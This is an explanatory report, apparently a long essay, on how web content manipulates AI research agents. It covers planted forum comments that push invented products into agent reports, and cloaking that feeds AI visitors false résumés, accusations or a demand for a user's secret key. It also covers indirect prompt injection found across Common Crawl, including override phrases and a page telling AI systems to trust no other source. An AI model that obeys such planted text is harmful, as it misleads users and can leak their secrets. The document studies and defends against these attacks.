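Results varied a lot by topic. Given exposure, STORM always named an invented roadside-assistance company but never named an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the company fits naturally into a discussion of breakdown services, while the model is more cautious about an unknown coin. This is plausible, but the samples are small. On the Xfinity topic, which has 33 questions, Co-STORM's mention rate given exposure was 41% in the main test and 72% in a separate test of text length, although both added about 13 words. Differences between topics could easily be due to chance or small changes in wording.

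### Full threads and the supplement test

Some agents can read whole pages, so the researchers repeated the three-page test with complete Reddit threads from an archive. A typical thread had about 1,000 words. They added a passage of about 130 words at the end, where an agent that truncates long pages might miss it. When exposed, Co-STORM named the product in 52.5% of reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. Across all questions, the rates were 18.8%, 30.7% and 18.3%, respectively.

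The researchers compare these conditional rates with the test that altered one snippet, and conclude that the extra text made little or only a modest difference. The test with three snippets is a closer comparison, and the conditional rates are 9–12 points lower than the rates in that test, so genuine text around a planted comment seems to help. Still, the planted passage got into a fifth to a third of all reports, even though it was less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved.

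By then, companies were already trying something similar. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that moderators of a subreddit on biohacking (experimenting on one's own body) had complained that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy were posting covertly so that chatbots would pick up their posts. According to TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, the moderators banned new standalone posts on both subjects and moved discussion to weekly threads. Moderators are well placed to notice promotional posts, but they can't easily tell whether the posts changed any chatbot's answers.

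In response, the Cornell team ran another simulation. They gave Co-STORM 460 questions from subreddits on supplements and peptides, mostly about substances with little formal evidence behind them. The added snippets promoted a compound that doesn't exist. The altered text reached the agent for 99 questions (21.5%). Of those 99 runs, 97 cited the text and 46 produced a report that named the compound, which is 46.5% of the runs where the agent received the text and 10% of all runs.

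In the main experiment, the two supplement topics, building muscle and losing weight, had almost no exposure. Many established health sites cover those topics. Few official pages discuss an unapproved peptide, so forum threads about one have less competition. A false recommendation could also do more damage.

### What the study can show about commercial systems

None of these rates applies to a commercial product. The team couldn't change the search results inside OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research, and they considered it unethical to post false recommendations on the live web. Instead, they gave both systems the same 176 questions and counted the citations to user-generated pages. These made up 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and three of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity for 19 questions.

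Citations don't include everything a system retrieved, so exposure could be higher than these figures suggest. But the figures don't show that a planted comment would succeed. The researchers infer that Gemini may be as vulnerable as the open systems, though a commercial agent could screen or weigh sources in ways the open systems don't. Only a test of the whole process would show whether Gemini is as vulnerable.

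Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) found a somewhat different pattern for political questions. For *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, they collected 4,200 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to questions about Japanese and American parties. About 30% of citations went to sources where anybody can publish after registering, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs. Zhang and colleagues give the range from that study as 7–30%. The text of the answers also tended to match these sources less closely than it matched sources that are harder to publish in. Mochizuki and colleagues planted nothing, so their figures measure how often the models cite sources where an attacker could publish, not how often an attack would succeed. Their category also includes blogs with a single author, which are much simpler to credit than shared pages.

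### Blocking, screening and comparing

The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated sites. The Cornell team ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM again while blocking eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Blocking them keeps out every comment planted there, but not comments on unlisted sites or a false file on a hacked university site.

Blocking reduced the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2 and the number of citations from 14.9 to 12.9. An AI grader's average score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. Such a small drop doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that no defence worked without degrading quality. The researchers argue that the grader mostly rewards good writing, so the absence of first-hand experience would hardly affect its scores. They may well be right, since a traveller asking which ferry crossing is roughest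 would lose the comments of regular passengers, but the experiment didn't measure that loss.

Input filtering checks each retrieved text before the agent uses it, for example by asking a language model whether a snippet looks manipulative. Zhang and colleagues calculated that screening only user-generated snippets would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and screening everything would add 33–61%. They did not determine how many planted comments this would catch.

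They did test a perplexity filter, which takes less compute. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a piece of text is to a language model. Some older attacks used garbled strings of words with very high perplexity, which such a filter could discard. The team compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones of similar length. The planted ones had slightly lower perplexity, because an AI model had written the additions in smooth prose while real commenters wrote as people do on forums. A standard filter would therefore have discarded genuine comments and kept the false ones.

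Reversing the filter wouldn't help much. The best of three versions had an AUROC of 0.675, meaning that when shown one planted and one ordinary snippet, it ranks them correctly about two times in three. Random guessing would score 0.5. A detector this inaccurate would remove many ordinary comments.

Output filtering looks for signs of manipulation in the finished report. The researchers compared the report from each successful attack with the one the same system wrote for the same question without the planted text. These pairs scored 0.86–0.89 on one measure of similarity in meaning, while pairs of clean reports on the same topic scored only 0.72–0.80. A filter that looked for unusual reports would have caught essentially nothing, and it would have needed a clean report for comparison.

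However, the clean pairs answered differently worded questions, which partly explains their lower scores. Two clean reports on the same question would be a fairer comparison. Overall similarity is also an insensitive test for this attack, which typically adds one name to a long report. A better test would probably be to list the recommended products and count the independent sources that support each one. SilverPath would then stand out because only a single comment mentions it.

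### Why "according to Reddit" is a poor credit

Zhang told 404 Media that it is hard to tell planted text from a real user's by content alone, since real users recommend restaurants too. An agent that can't tell whether a comment is honest can still report accurately who made it. "According to Reddit, SilverPath is the best app" misattributes the comment, because Reddit hosts the recommendation but didn't write or check it, and other commenters in the thread may disagree.

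"Reddit users recommend SilverPath" is worse, because it turns one person into a group. Something similar happened in the supplement test, where the added text was a single first-person account of switching from a real compound to the invented one. Co-STORM's report said that "some" users had switched, placed them among the 19% of users who had found the original less effective, and gave no sign that the whole claim came from one comment.

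A better sentence would be "One commenter recommended SilverPath in a Reddit thread, and no other source mentions it." This would be accurate whether the commenter was a satisfied customer, a marketing firm or a researcher. It also shows the reader how little support the recommendation has.

An agent's general sense of which sources are trustworthy can't correct the problem. Zhang said in the same interview that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article almost the same. Schuster and colleagues did measure a preference for governments, but it wouldn't help here, because no government page contradicts a claim about an app that doesn't exist.

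### Usernames and dates

Academic citation rules already cover comments. The American Psychological Association, as quoted by Royal Roads University, tells writers to credit the person who left the comment, using the real name or username shown with it. The Reddit examples in LaGuardia Community College Library's *APA* guide start with the username and the date of the post, followed by the thread and the site to show where the words appeared.

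A username shows which account posted the text, but it is weak evidence of who runs the account. One person or company can run several. The biohacking moderator told 404 Media about a thread in which someone asked for advice on cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app. After people replied, the poster edited the question to include a link to the app. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments. If so, an agent that counted usernames in that thread would have overestimated the number of independent people.

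People in the thread replied to the post before the link was added, but later readers see their replies under a post that contains it. Reddit shows only the current wording of an edited post, so an agent should give the date it read the text as well as the date of posting. Dates can also show that a comment is far too old to answer the question, or much newer than the discussion around it. Google's AI Overviews once advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. Readers would have recognised the joke more easily if the advice had appeared with its age and its author's username.

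Google has since started to show more of this information. In May 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced that AI answers would display a creator's name, handle or community name next to links to discussions. A handle identifies the contributor, but the original problem remains if the answer gives only the name of the community. The heading above the quotations also matters. According to Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice*, Google's sample put quotes from Reddit and other forums under the title "Expert Advice", although a Reddit account does not show that its owner is an expert.

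The snippet or extracted text often leaves out the username. In that case, the agent can write "an unidentified contributor to a Reddit thread", or open the thread and look for the name.

### Revision histories as evidence

"According to Wikipedia" is a somewhat better credit than "according to Reddit", because an article is meant to be a joint text that its editors agree on. But a sentence that somebody added four minutes ago doesn't yet have anyone's agreement. Wikipedia keeps a public revision history, a list of an article's saved versions with the editor, time and usually a short note for each. With it, an agent can find out who added a sentence and what other editors have done with it since:

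1. Record the revision number of the version that the agent read. Purdue OWL's *Reference List*, a guide to APA style, likewise recommends linking to the dated version under "View History", because the current page may change.
2. Search the older versions for the point at which the sentence first appears. If the article has 1,000 versions, an agent can check the middle one, discard half of the list and repeat, which takes about ten checks. This shortcut can fail if editors have removed the sentence and put it back, so the agent then has to go through the versions around each change.
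3. Read the entry for the revision that introduced the sentence. Its editor is the contributor to credit, unless that person copied the sentence from elsewhere.
4. Look at the later revisions to see whether other editors kept, reworded or removed it.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, offers free tools for reading these histories. It also sells a service, Wikimedia Enterprise, to heavy users, including AI companies. According to the service's *Data Model and Data Dictionary*, each article comes with details of its latest revision, such as the editor's name, number of edits and date of first edit. These details describe only the most recent change, so an agent that credited the whole article to that editor would repeat the mistake of crediting Ilse Warrender with everything under her byline.

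The service also estimates how likely other editors are to undo the latest change. In an example from Wikimedia Enterprise, an editor with 1,632 edits tried to simplify one table cell in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics. The model estimated a 72% chance that this harmless-looking change would be undone. Editors undo each other's work over layout and style as well as accuracy, so a high score is a reason to check the change but doesn't show that it is false. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* says that none of these indicators is a judgement of accuracy or truth.

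Editors write their own notes, so the notes need checking too. The data dictionary includes a sample record in which a bot notes that it reformatted one link, but the article's length drops from 305,917 to 240,501 characters. Someone may have put the sample together from unrelated records. In a live article, a mismatch that large would be a good reason to compare the two versions.

Later revisions are the best evidence of how settled a passage is. Wikimedia Enterprise holds that trust in an edit can grow only over several revisions, however experienced the first editor was. Other people need to have had a real chance to object. A sentence that survives 50 edits to its section in a month has probably had several critical readers, while one that sits untouched for five years in an obscure article may have had none. In 2022, editors of Chinese Wikipedia discovered that one contributor had written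 hundreds of fake articles on Russian history, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. The number of people watching an article and the number of editors who have worked on the passage are therefore more useful than the passage's age alone.

These differences can go straight into the wording of an answer. Suppose that an invented Wikipedia article on the Port Ansel ferry gives its first sailing as 1912:

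| What the agent finds | A suitable credit |
|---|---|
| The date has survived many edits to the same paragraph and cites a harbour record | "Wikipedia's article, citing the harbour record, gives 1912" |
| A new account added the date an hour ago, without a source | "An unsourced edit to Wikipedia from today gives 1912" |
| Editors keep changing the date between 1912 and 1921 | "Wikipedia's editors disagree about whether it was 1912 or 1921" |
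| An editor added the date and another removed it the same day | "A Wikipedia editor briefly gave the date as 1912, and another removed it" |

The last case matters most for agents that read cached copies, which may have been saved during the few minutes the sentence was on the page. Comparing the cached copy with the current page would reveal the removal. The removal would not prove the sentence false, because vandals also remove true statements, so the agent still needs to read the note on the removal and any source the editors cite.

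Wikimedia is building a simpler tool to help AI companies and others credit its projects. The plan, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Hypothesis] 5.3.3*, an entry in its public task tracker, includes a count of each article's contributors. The developers had yet to decide whether to count people whose edits were reversed. Either way, a total for the article could mislead readers about a single sentence, because an article with 2,000 contributors can contain a line that only one of them wrote and nobody else has read.

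Wikipedia's administrators can hide parts of a page's history, such as a revision's text, edit summary or editor's name, for example when they contain private information. If the name is hidden, the agent can give the date of the edit and state that the editor is unknown.

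## Pages that show AI visitors a different text

A web server can check who is requesting a page, then send people one text and AI systems another from the same address. Doing this to mislead is called cloaking, and search engines have dealt with it for about twenty years.

### How a server recognises an AI visitor

The simplest way for a site to recognize an AI visitor is to check the user-agent header, a line in each request that names the visiting software. OpenAI's live fetcher uses the name ChatGPT-User, for example, and Anthropic's uses Claude-User. AI companies publish these names so that sites can decide whether to allow their software. A site that wants to mislead the software needs only one rule that sends a different file when the header contains one of these names.

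Any program can put any name in the header, so a carefully configured server also checks the network address. Several AI companies publish the addresses their fetchers use. Other agents may be recognizable because they connect from data centres, and few people browse the web from there. Lists of crawler addresses are also for sale. *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016), a study led by Google, examined ten cloaking packages from underground forums, priced from $167 to $13,188. Three of them used the same list of 54,166 addresses, which cost $350 a year.

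A website can also recognise a program by its behaviour. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025), a paper from the software company JFrog, mentions browser settings that automation tools leave switched on, forms filled in instantly and unnatural mouse movements. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) adds the timing of an agent's traffic and how it sets up encrypted connections.

AI browsers, which work inside an ordinary-looking browser window, can be harder to spot. For Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls*, journalists asked OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet for a 9,000-word subscriber article from MIT Technology Review, and both retrieved it. The standard versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity replied that the magazine had blocked their crawlers.

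The model can't detect the switch from the text it receives. It gets one complete page from the right address over a valid HTTPS connection, and the page need not contain any sign that another version exists. The user may not detect the switch either, because someone who follows the citation gets the version for people, doesn't find the quoted sentence, and will probably conclude that the AI made it up.

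### SPLX's invented designer and job applicants

SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two demonstrations by the company, which sells security for AI systems. In the first, SPLX built a website for Zerphina Quortane, an invented designer from Portland, Oregon. People saw an ordinary biography and portfolio, while ChatGPT, Perplexity and the AI browsers received a profile that accused her of sabotaging products and behaving unethically. SPLX reports that Atlas and other AI tools repeated the accusations and that neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity detected a problem. "It's very easy to serve different content based on the header," SPLX researcher Ivan Vlahov told CyberScoop, a security news site.

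SPLX warns that one rule on a server could change how AI systems describe a person. But the person writing the rule must control a page that the systems will read, so a stranger couldn't do this to a real designer's portfolio without breaking into the site. The altered page's description of the designer as a saboteur was also a clue to the tampering, since designers don't normally describe themselves that way on their own websites.

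The second demonstration is more realistic, because the person with a motive to deceive also controls the page. SPLX invented a job and five applicants, each with an online résumé. Four résumés were the same for every visitor, but the fifth, Natalie Carter's, showed AI visitors grander job titles and extra claims of leadership. SPLX had Atlas score the five pages out of 100, then gave the same model local files of the résumés that people see.

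| Applicant | Score from the web pages | Score from the résumés people see |
|---|---|---|
| Natalie Carter | 88 | 26 |
| Jessica Morales | 78 | 78 |
| Brian Lee | 38 | 38 |
| Marcus Nguyen | 34 | 34 |
| Danielle Price | 27 | 27 |

The other four scores didn't change, so the move from web pages to files probably doesn't explain Carter's 62-point drop. But SPLX gives only one set of scores for each condition and doesn't report how many times it ran either test. A human recruiter would also have preferred the inflated résumé, so the model's judgement was not really at fault. Attribution wouldn't have exposed the trick, because Carter would be the author of both versions. An answer could credit her correctly and still mislead the recruiter about what her public résumé contains.

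### Zychlinski's page for agents only

Before SPLX published its tests, Zychlinski argued that cloaking could also take control of an agent. He set up an internal website with a manual for programmers. The server sent people the manual, but when it recognised an agent, it sent a page requiring a secret key stored on the user's computer as proof of identity. Zychlinski tested the attack in Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it worked with all three.

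This shows that three models from 2025, in one tool, could be induced to use a secret key. It doesn't show that cloaking made them easier to fool, because Zychlinski didn't test a page that showed the same demand to every visitor. Cloaking does hide the demand from people, since anyone who checked the address afterwards would find a harmless manual. Zychlinski also argues that sites can reliably distinguish agents from people, but bases this on a list of known traits and doesn't measure how often a server would misclassify a visitor.

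### Google's cloaking detector

To catch a server that treats visitors differently, an investigator can visit it several times under different identities. The detector that Invernizzi and colleagues built in 2016 did this on a large scale. It dealt with the reverse of SPLX's trick: scammers showed Google's crawler a harmless page and showed people a shop selling counterfeit luxury goods, for example. The detector worked as follows:

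1. It opened each page with 11 browser profiles. Some used Chrome on a desktop computer or an Android phone, and others a bare download program. They connected from Google's own network, a cloud data centre, a home or a mobile network, and some arrived as if from a Google search.
2. Each profile visited three times, making 33 visits in all.
3. For every pair of profiles, software compared the visible text, the code, the page structure, the embedded images, the screenshots, the network requests, and the topics of the text and pictures.
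4. It made the same comparisons between the three visits by each profile, to measure how much the page changed on its own.
5. A classifier made of many decision trees learned from labelled examples which differences pointed to cloaking.

The repeated visits allow for changes over time. The classifier received each difference between two profiles both as it stood and as a ratio:

relative difference = difference between profiles ÷ difference between visits by the same profile

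Suppose a news site's text differs by 30% between a phone and Google's crawler, and by 25% between two visits from the same phone. The ratio of these differences is 1.2, and the site is probably just updating its headlines. If a shop's text differs by 30% between the phone and the crawler but by only 1% between two visits from the phone, the ratio is 30.

Phone layouts and regional editions differ from the standard page on every visit, so distinguishing them from cloaking requires another kind of evidence, and comparing the pages' topics helps. CNN's phone and desktop pages differ in content but cover the same subjects, whereas a cloaked page may show a harmless article to one visitor and a handbag shop to another. The classifier was also trained on popular websites, many of which adapt to phones and locations for legitimate reasons.

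The team trained and tested the system on 94,946 labelled addresses, 75,079 from popular websites and 19,867 from storefronts suspected of cloaking. It classified 95.5% correctly. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the popular sites and missed 18% of the storefronts. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, since a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 79% on this mix.

Many of the false alarms came from pages that changed between visits, as the team hadn't required all 33 to happen within a set time. Others came from failed connections and from a security screen that delayed some profiles. Some of the missed storefronts had closed, and others didn't cloak at all, so the true miss rate is probably lower than 18%.

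### How often sites single out AI agents

In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray applied the same idea to AI agents in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*. Their system, Parallax, fetches a page under the name Chrome, then under 15 other names in random order, with two more Chrome fetches along the way. In the main test, all requests came from the same program and network, so they differed only in the declared name and, for one of the 15, the requested format.

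Chen and colleagues got usable results from 4,705 popular sites. Requests under the name ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome on 74% of them, a refusal on 21% and altered text on 5%. Most of the altered text had little to do with AI, since an unknown research bot also received altered text on 2.9% of the sites. The researchers read the suspicious passages themselves and found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy. Two served documentation for coding agents, one served an introduction for AI readers, and one, a major news publisher, served a bank's advertisement.

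These are minimum figures. The researchers couldn't send requests from an AI company's own IP addresses, so they would have missed most cloaking aimed only at visitors whose identity the site can confirm.

Their results also show why a single comparison isn't enough. When they compared two Chrome fetches, 7.2% of the sites appeared to treat Chrome differently from itself. The same test flagged 7.7–8.9% of sites for the AI names. Parallax reduced the chance rate to 0.9%, but that is still about 42 sites, ten times the number with AI-only messages. Repeating the test four or five days later did much to separate real alterations from chance differences. Of the alterations for AI names, 90% appeared again, compared with 5 of the 41 pages flagged by chance.

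### TIME's pages for AI systems

TIME began selling advertisements aimed at AI agents on 28 July 2026. Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, requested one health article repeatedly and changed only the user-agent header. The site returned 303,235 bytes of ordinary web page when the header named Chrome, and 13,409 bytes of Markdown when it named Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The Markdown version of a page listing the year's best inventions also contained questions and answers about Ally Bank, labeled as sponsored. The version for people did not mention the bank, and neither people nor Google's search crawler received the Markdown. MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier* reports that The Register, a technology news site, repeated the finding.

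Sites have good reasons to give agents a simpler page. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reports that Markdown makes a page easier for AI systems to read by removing the design and images, and that TIME hoped this would help it appear in AI answers. Some sites also assemble the text in advance for crawlers that can't run scripts and would otherwise receive an almost empty page. Agents lose nothing important from either practice, as long as the article itself is the same.

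The version of a page that a site gives AI systems should make the same claims as the version for people, and people should be able to open it. Many sites allow this by sending Markdown to any visitor whose software requests it, or by publishing a file for AI systems at a known address. The site should also name the supplier of any third-party content.

TIME labels its advertisements and names the advertiser, although no rule requires this, but it does worse on the other points. Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, found no link or separate address where a person could read the Markdown version. On the pages with advertisements, the advertiser's text made up 41–70% of the document and came before the article. The label appears only once, at the top of the block. Retrieval software often splits long pages into pieces, and a piece from the middle of the block would contain the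 advertiser's claims without the label.

The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) reports that Perplexity, which licenses TIME's articles, called the advertisements deceptive. The label makes it hard to show that TIME meant to mislead anyone. But a model that receives an unlabelled piece may still attribute the bank's opinion of itself to a news magazine, and readers cannot easily find the text that caused the error.

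### Checking a page with a second fetch

An agent could run a much smaller version of these tests:

1. Fetch the page under the agent's own name. If the site refuses, stop and report the refusal, since coming back under a browser's name would override the site's decision.
2. Fetch it twice more as an ordinary browser within a minute or two, preferably from another network.
3. Extract the main text of all three copies with the same software, and ignore anything that also differs between the two browser copies.
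4. Compare the remaining differences claim by claim, looking at names, numbers, dates, recommendations and words such as "not".
5. If a claim differs, repeat the fetches later to rule out an ordinary update.

Suppose that a user asks about the cancellation terms of an invented hotel in Port Ansel:

| Part of the page | First browser copy | Second browser copy | Agent's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu and photographs | Present | Present | Missing |
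| Weather | Rain | Showers | Showers |
| Latest free cancellation | Two days before arrival | Two days before arrival | Two hours before arrival |

The missing menu is a layout difference, and the weather changed for every visitor. The cancellation terms matter because a guest who relied on the agent's copy could lose a deposit.

A measure of how much text has changed could easily miss this. Chen and colleagues compare pages by their overlapping five-word sequences. A 400-word hotel page has 396 such sequences, and replacing "days" with "hours" changes five of them. The two copies then share 391 of 401 distinct sequences, a difference of about 0.025. Parallax starts to count a difference at 0.05. Its other measure, which looks for added sentences, ignores sentences that mostly match the browser's copy. An agent therefore needs to compare claims as well as the amount of text, which language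 models can do.

### When the second fetch fails

Matching copies don't prove that people see the same page, because a server that recognises both fetches as automated can send the false text each time. This is likely when an AI company sends the second request from one of its published addresses, whatever browser or crawler name the request gives. Two of the packages that Invernizzi and colleagues examined could also treat anyone who returned within 24 hours as a crawler, so a second visit in that period might get the false text even if it looked like a person's. An archived copy gives another comparison, but a server can recognise an archive's crawler too.

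The testing software can also change how a site responds. Lane first tested TIME with curl, a common download program, and found that the site refused requests sent as GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User. He had worked out a commercial explanation before he sent the same names from a Python program, and all three received the Markdown. TIME's servers had apparently refused the earlier requests because the way curl opens an encrypted connection didn't fit the names it gave. Schmalbach also reported that TIME blocked GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, and took this as a deliberate choice about each bot, but he may have run into the same problem.

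Extra fetches take time and put more load on websites. Parallax makes 18 requests per page in its main test, which takes about a minute. The three-fetch check would need 90 requests for 30 pages, so an agent might save it for claims that appear on only one site, especially claims that would benefit the site's owner.

The second fetch also raises a question of honesty, because it presents an agent as a person's browser. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search companies use such a fetch to find text meant only for agents, but warn that agents could take their results as a reason to pose as browsers all the time, which would undermine the system of declared names. Zychlinski does recommend that agents vary their technical traits to blend in with people. An agent checking an important claim could avoid the pretence by asking the user to open the page, which takes only a moment.

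A comparison that finds a difference shows only that the server sent two texts. The site's owner, an intruder, an advertising company or the operator of a gateway could be responsible. The version shown to humans can also be the false one, as with the counterfeit shops in Google's study.

### Citing a page that has two versions

If the copies make the same claims, an ordinary citation is enough. If they disagree, an answer should give the version that the user can check and mention the other: "The hotel's public page allows free cancellation until two days before arrival. The copy its server sent to this assistant allowed it until two hours before, so it's worth confirming the terms before booking." The agent should keep both texts, along with the time of each fetch and the name it gave the server, because the difference may be gone by the time anyone investigates.

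An agent should credit text that appears only in its copy of a page separately from the rest of the page. "TIME describes Ally Bank as the only bank built for life today" would present an advertiser's slogan as the magazine's judgement. A correct version is "Ally Bank calls itself the only bank built for life today, in an advertisement that TIME shows only to AI systems." If the agent can't tell who supplied such a passage, it can name TIME as the host and leave the author unspecified.

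An agent that has read only the shortened text a site gives to bots can report what that text contains, but it shouldn't write that "the article doesn't mention any risks", because the version for people may mention them. In tests by Chen and colleagues, six open-weight models answered questions from both the full browser page and the shorter text. The share of pages on which the answers differed in ways that mattered to the user was 61–78 percentage points higher than when both copies came from a browser.

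## Instructions written into pages for AI readers

A site owner can try to influence AI systems by writing an instruction to them into the same page that everyone receives, usually where people won't see it. This is indirect prompt injection, called indirect because the instruction reaches the model through a page rather than from the user.

Instructions written into a web page can work because a language model has no separate channel for instructions. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining prompt injection* that the model receives a single sequence of tokens, and that nothing in it marks which part is the developer's instructions. The model therefore has to infer which to obey among the developer's rules, the user's question and the fetched page.

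### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

In April 2026, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common such instructions are. They worked as follows:

1. They took about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts.
2. From earlier research and reports of attacks, they collected typical phrases, such as requests to disregard earlier instructions. They varied the verbs and nouns to get 3,963 search phrases.
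3. An algorithm that looks for all the phrases in one pass found 27,860 matches. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, added 3,346.
4. Software grouped matches with the same phrase, surroundings and position. Two reviewers then judged whether each group, or each remaining single match, was really an instruction to an AI system.

The team confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches. The Censys and Shodan results can't show how common the practice is, because the team found them by searching for the phrases. In Common Crawl, the team confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The true number is higher, since the search missed unusual wordings, most other languages, text inside images, and anything a site shows only to AI agents.

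Most of the instructions were copies of one another. 54 wordings accounted for 95% of them, and the most common was an instruction for the model to return random numbers.

### Quoting an instruction and giving one

The reviewers rejected 57% of the Common Crawl matches. Many came from tutorials, documentation, code samples and news articles about prompt injection, which quote the same phrases to explain them.

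A writer can quote an instruction without wanting readers to follow it. Suppose that Ilse Warrender writes a second essay, this time about chatbots, and quotes an instruction from a hotel's site for AI systems to recommend the hotel. She isn't recommending anything herself, so an agent that obeyed the instruction would be treating her quotation as a request. It would also be wrong for an agent to report Warrender for trying to manipulate AI systems, because the hotel wrote the instruction.

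A phrase search can't distinguish a quoted instruction from a real one, so the reviewers looked at the thousand characters around each match and the part of the page that contained it. A sentence introducing the words, a code box or an article about AI security all suggest a quotation. Hidden text suggests a real instruction, since an author who quotes something normally wants people to read it.

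The team made an exception for HTTP headers, accepting every match there without judging its context. Headers are labels that a server sends ahead of the page, and browsers don't display them. Nobody writes tutorials there, so skipping the context check was reasonable, but these matches make up 5,408 of the 12,075 confirmed cases in Common Crawl. Reviewers therefore judged only a little over half of the total. They also checked samples of each other's work, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed.

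### Who writes the instructions

For Common Crawl, the researchers also worked out who had added each instruction:

| Who added it | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| A contributor, such as a job advertiser | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A commenter or forum user | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

An embedded instruction is therefore usually not a sign of hacking, because either the site's operator wrote it or someone else added it in a way the site allows.

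None of these categories covers intruders, however. If an intruder had added a line to a site's own pages, the reviewers would probably have counted it as the operator's, so 80.6% could be too high. Two other findings suggest that the error is small. First, many of the instructions serve purposes that wouldn't benefit an intruder. Across all three sources, about 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted work, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by telling AI assistants to begin a job application with a telltale phrase. Second, of the pages for which the team found a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then, whereas the median hacked page in the Indonesian gambling study appeared clean after 33 hours.

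Counting by site changes the percentages, because one operator can put the same line on thousands of pages by editing a template, while commenters add theirs one at a time. Operators account for 63% of the sites, commenters for 28% and contributors for 9%. An agent that finds an instruction on an unfamiliar site shouldn't assume that a commenter is very unlikely to have written it just because commenters wrote 1.8% of the total.

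The position and purpose of the particular instruction are better evidence:

- A copyright warning in a header almost certainly comes from the operator. Articles on the site are still by their named authors, and an agent has no reason to discard them.
- A line in a job advertisement that asks AI applicants to identify themselves comes from the employer, and the job site only hosts it.
- An instruction in a reply under an article comes from whoever posted the reply.
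- A hidden block on a school's site that sends readers to a casino works against the school's interests, so an intruder is the likeliest author.

### A page that calls itself the authority

One recurring wording describes the page as the authoritative source on its subject and instructs AI systems to trust no other source, cite the page, and give it prominence. Khodayari and colleagues found this wording 541 times, but every instance was on one host, so the count reflects a single operator's decision.

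The claim to authority doesn't help an agent decide whom to trust, because any page can contain it. It could be true on the Port Ansel harbour office's ferry timetable page, for example, but a scammer's page about airline phone numbers can contain the same sentence.

The demand to distrust other sources would do more damage. An agent that obeyed it would stop comparing the page with other evidence, so it could miss a false phone number or an altered paragraph. If the page's status matters to an answer, the agent can write, "The site's operator describes it as the authoritative source on this subject." It should credit that description to the operator even when the article has a byline, because a sentence that recurs on 540 pages probably comes from a template rather than from each article's author.

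### Google's scan

Google published its own scan in the same month, also using Common Crawl, whose monthly releases each contain two to three billion pages. Google searched for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the document. People checked the results. Here too, most initial matches were harmless, and many were teaching material.

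Google sorted the real instructions by purpose. Some were pranks, such as a request to change the assistant's tone. Others asked AI tools to include useful context in their summaries or promoted a business. Some were meant to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The malicious ones were meant to steal data or delete the user's files. Google found few attempts at theft and no significant number of advanced attacks, such as those using methods researchers had already published. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work.

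The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a period of only three months. Google gives no absolute numbers, so this could mean a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The scan left out most social media because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers. Google planned a separate study of social media.

In both scans, most instructions were crude and few were malicious. But both teams searched the same archive for similar phrases, so they would have missed many of the same instructions. More serious attempts exist. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

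### Testing the instructions on 13 models

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 differently worded instructions, chosen at random. They asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each instruction, and gave every model each page in four forms, for 5,200 trials in all. They read each response to see whether the model had followed the instruction.

| Form of the page | Instruction followed | No usable response |
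|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

A "snapshot" here is a structured description of the displayed page, not an archive's copy. Small models reading plain text followed 8% of the instructions, the highest rate. Larger and commercial models reading plain text followed 2.4–3.4%.

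The researchers conclude that page structure protects models because it shows that an instruction was in a comment or a hidden element. In plain text, the same words look like part of the article. The failures in the last column have little effect on this conclusion. They happened because some pages were too long for some models, and excluding them raises the rate to only 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses.

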